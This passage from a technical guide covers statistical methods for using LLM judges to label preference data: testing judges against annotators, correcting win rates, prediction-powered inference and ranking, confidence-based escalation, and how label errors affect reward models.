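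Across all the data sets, which include images, Gemma-3-12B passed on 8 of 17, Qwen3-14B on 5 of 12 and Qwen3-8B on 4 of 12. The two small Llamas and Gemma-3-4B passed on two each, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20. A model counted as passing if any of up to five prompting methods worked, so these counts are generous.

About 100 items are often enough for the test, but choices between two labels need more. In simulations with 200 items, models that were better than the annotators passed 82% of the time with two labels and at least 98% of the time with four or more. The test is also unreliable when people barely agree. When alpha was below 0.05, a simulated model that answered at random passed in 62 to 92% of runs. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which rules out most of their data sets on preferences between generated images, videos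 or speech.

A model can also pass on the whole pool of annotators and still match some of them poorly. Four models passed overall on a conversation-safety data set. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three, all large commercial models, failed among Latinx annotators.

A model that passes can stand in for one annotator, but passing doesn't show that its labels are as good as a majority vote. Neither test can detect mistakes that the model shares with people.

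### Correcting a win rate

The team may care less about single labels than about a total, such as how often people prefer system X to system Y. In the earlier example, a judge that was right on 70% of pairs in both directions reported X's true win rate of 60% as only 54%:

reported win rate = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

If the team knows how often the judge is right in each direction, it can undo the error:

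true win rate = (reported win rate + accuracy when Y wins − 1) / (accuracy when X wins + accuracy when Y wins − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.4, or 60%. It comes from medicine, where it is used to correct for screening-test errors when estimating how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They tested it on Chatbot Arena votes about six chatbots, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes to measure its errors. The correction brought the average error in every chatbot's win rate close to zero.

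The correction still works if the judge favours Y, provided the team measures the judge's two accuracies on comparisons of X and Y. It fails if the team uses accuracies measured on other systems. Suppose X should still win 60% of the pairs. The judge was right 70% of the time in both directions on last year's chatbots, but Y's style now biases it towards Y, so it is right on 60% of the pairs that X should win and 80% of those that Y should win. It therefore picks X in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 44%, of pairs. With last year's accuracies, the formula turns this into (0.44 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 35%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected figure.

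*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that correcting a judge's verdicts can make a comparison between two systems less accurate, although the labels recorded correctness rather than preference. Two large models judged biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but it trailed by 12 to 13 points in the raw verdicts and by 22 to 33 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero, after a correction that used the same error rates for both systems. The judges were far less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. Fiedler advises teams to measure a judge's accuracy separately for each system and to treat any clear difference as a warning.

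A judge can overrate a system without preferring its style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate systems less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The paper recommends calibrating each judge separately for each system it rates.

### When the correction costs more than it gains

Dividing by a small number magnifies noise. With 450 human labels and a judge that is right 70% of the time, the corrected win rate has a margin of error of almost 11 points. If the team ignored the judge and counted only the 450 human labels, the margin would be 4.5 points.

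Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem. It starts from the human labels and uses the model's labels only to adjust for luck in which pairs people happened to check:

estimate = human win rate on checked pairs + weight × (model's win rate on all pairs − model's win rate on checked pairs)

Suppose people prefer X in 61% of the checked pairs. The model prefers X in 55% of those pairs but only 54% of all 50,000, so the checked pairs slightly overrepresent cases that favor X. A weight of 1 subtracts the full one-point difference, which gives an estimate of 60%. The best weight depends on how informative the model's labels are. For a model that is right 70% of the time, it is about 0.39, which gives 60.6%. If the model's labels were worthless, the weight would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

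The next table shows the margins of error for a true win rate of 60% and 450 human labels. They are calculated from the standard formulas and ignore the small sampling error in the 50,000 model labels. The last column shows how many human labels it would take, without a model, to get the same margin as prediction-powered inference.

| Judge's accuracy, both directions | Direct correction | Prediction-powered | Equivalent human labels |
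|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | ±10.6 | ±4.2 | 530 |
| 80% | ±6.2 | ±3.6 | 690 |
| 85% | ±4.7 | ±3.3 | 870 |
| 90% | ±3.5 | ±2.8 | 1,220 |

If a judge model is right 70% of the time, 50,000 of its labels are worth about 80 extra human ones. Direct correction beats using human labels alone only if the judge is right at least about 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges reached that level on Chatbot Arena, although stronger ones came closer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds that the prediction-powered approach outperforms direct correction most when the judge is close to guessing.

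Direct correction has one advantage, which is that it stays accurate even if X wins more often in the checked sample than in the full collection, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference needs the checked pairs to be a random sample of the pairs in question, but it is usually the better choice for a team that can draw one. However, it does not fully correct for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

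### Ranking several systems

A team comparing more than two systems will want to know which positions in the ranking are certain. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) combines a few human comparisons with many by a model to give each system a range of possible ranks. The method first estimates each system's win rate against the others by prediction-powered inference. It then calculates a region that contains all the true win rates with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and checks for each pair of systems whether the region leaves any doubt about which is ahead.

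A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems certainly ahead of it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number certainly behind it. If A and B are certainly ahead of C, D and E but might be in either order, each could rank first or second.

With enough human comparisons, the ranges contain the true ranks of all systems at once with at least the chosen probability. This holds however closely the model agrees with people, though a poor model makes the ranges wider. In tests on Chatbot Arena data, ranges based only on comparisons by GPT-3.5, Claude 3 or GPT-4 often conflicted with human preferences.

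The method assumes that the pairs of systems people compare are chosen at random. But voting sites often choose pairs based on earlier votes, for example to separate two systems that are nearly tied. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair. In simulations, their method cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that unless the judge is perfect, a site must keep choosing some pairs at random.

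Human votes alone can leave a ranking very uncertain. Sargent and colleagues cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, where the top model's range of possible ranks was 1 to 29.

### Improving individual labels

The team can't tell from a corrected total which of the 50,000 labels are wrong. If it needs the labels themselves, the cheapest improvement is to show the judge every pair in both orders. Averaging the two orders raised mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5% across the 50 judges and eight benchmarks that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested. Using both orders doubles the number of calls, but it also identifies the pairs on which the judge's choice changes with the order.

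Adding judges has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a cheap judging model had made with high confidence. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

A learned combination can do better than a vote by giving some judges more weight. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten judges score 2,000 responses, each on one aspect such as truthfulness or clarity, and trained a small neural network to turn the ten scores into an overall rating. The network explained 58% of the variation in ratings, against 50% for the plain average of the judges and 35% for the best single judge. Simple linear rescaling reached 54%, so more than half of the gain over the average came from learning how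 the raters used the scale. The ratings came from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model playing 14 characters, such as a child or a professor, so the result may not hold for human ratings.

### Keeping only the confident labels

Another option is to accept a small model's label only when its confidence is high and to pass the other pairs on. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this with a guarantee on the level of agreement with human labels. The smallest judge labels a pair and gives a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, a larger judge labels the pair instead. If no judge is confident enough, the pair stays unlabelled and can go to a person.

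The thresholds come from about 500 pairs with human labels. For a single judge, the procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates the highest error rate consistent with the data at 90% confidence, and it stops before that rate exceeds the team's limit. Suppose 200 of the pairs clear a threshold and the judge gets 20 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as about 13%. A team that wants 85% agreement could safely use that threshold, but a team that wants 90% would need a higher one.

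The method depends on a useful measure of confidence, but small judges' own probabilities are a poor one. On one set of chatbot comparisons, Mistral-7B's probabilities were slightly worse than guessing at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.46. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge up to five times, each time with a few examples of a different annotator's choices, and average the results. This raised Mistral's AUROC to 0.63 and cut its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.08.

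Most of GPT-4's improvement in calibration seems to come from averaging over several prompts, although the paper attributes it to simulating different annotators. The calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.11 when the choices in the examples were random, and to 0.10 when they came from real annotators. A team that doesn't know who gave each label can therefore probably still get most of the improvement.

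The following results are averages over 1,000 random splits of the data:

| | Summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 90% | 85% |
| Pairs that received a label | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Share of those labels from Mistral-7B | 28.3% | 23.7% |
| Share from GPT-3.5 | 28.2% | 58.8% |
| Share from GPT-4 | 43.5% | 17.5% |
| Splits that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |

If the team's 50,000 pairs were like those from Chatbot Arena, the three judges would label about 31,600 of them at the 85% target, and 7,500 of those labels would come from the 7-billion-parameter model. Having annotators label the other 18,400 pairs at $5 each would cost about $92,000. A lower target leaves fewer pairs unlabelled. At 80%, with one prompt per judge, the same three judges labelled 77.6% of pairs for about a fifth of what GPT-4 would cost. GPT-4 alone labelled every pair but agreed with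 people on only 77.8% of them.

Prompting each judge five times can eliminate the savings. At the 85% target, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. Prompting each judge once cost about two thirds as much as GPT-4 and still produced labels for 60.9% of pairs.

The guarantee holds only if the 500 calibration pairs come from the same source as the pairs to be labelled. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on pairs from some chatbots and tested on pairs from others, they still met their targets in more than 90% of runs, but this isn't guaranteed in general. The guarantee also covers only average agreement across all accepted labels. Agreement could be 95% on factual questions and 70% on poems, so a team that needs reliable labels for poems has to calibrate on poems.

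People also tend to disagree on the pairs left over. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority label on these pairs, compared with 90% on the accepted ones. A single annotator would therefore provide only one person's opinion, and getting a majority label would take several people.

### What wrong labels do to the next model

If the team trains a reward model on its 50,000 labels, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and the judge reverses a random 20% of labels. The share of labels for A falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The score difference that a Bradley–Terry model learns shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. More data can make up for the weaker signal. For estimating which response people prefer, 50,000 labels with 20% random errors are about as useful as 18,000 clean ones. This is because the errors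 reduce the signal to 0.6 of its original size, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the signal.

Collecting more labels from the same judge does not correct its systematic errors. If people choose the longer response 55% of the time and the judge does so 70% of the time, a model trained on the judge's labels will learn the 70% rate, and more labels will only make its estimate of that rate more precise.

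Few studies have measured the difference. Sprejer and colleagues deliberately corrupted the ratings used to train their combination of judges. When 30% of the simulated raters added random noise of up to 3 points on a ten-point scale, the system still explained more than 50% of the variation, compared with 58% without the noise. When half of the raters avoided the ends of the scale, the figure fell below 40%. The comparison is uneven because the second test corrupted a larger share of raters. Avoiding extreme scores also leaves the order of two responses unchanged, so it would do little harm to preference labels.

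Mukherjee and Sitaram's LLMBar experiment is closer to the team's situation. In it, a small model scored 46% after training on a judge's verdicts and 83% after training on human labels. But the LLMBar pairs were built to mislead judges, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary data.

The team can look for systematic errors by comparing how often the judge and the annotators chose the longer response in the 450 pairs the team has already paid for. If the judge and the annotators disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the margin of error on the difference between their rates is a little under 5 points. That is small enough to detect the 11-point excess that GPT-4o-mini showed in *PRIMEAPE*, but not a bias of 2 or 3 points. The same check works for other measurable features, such as headings, lists or which system wrote the response.
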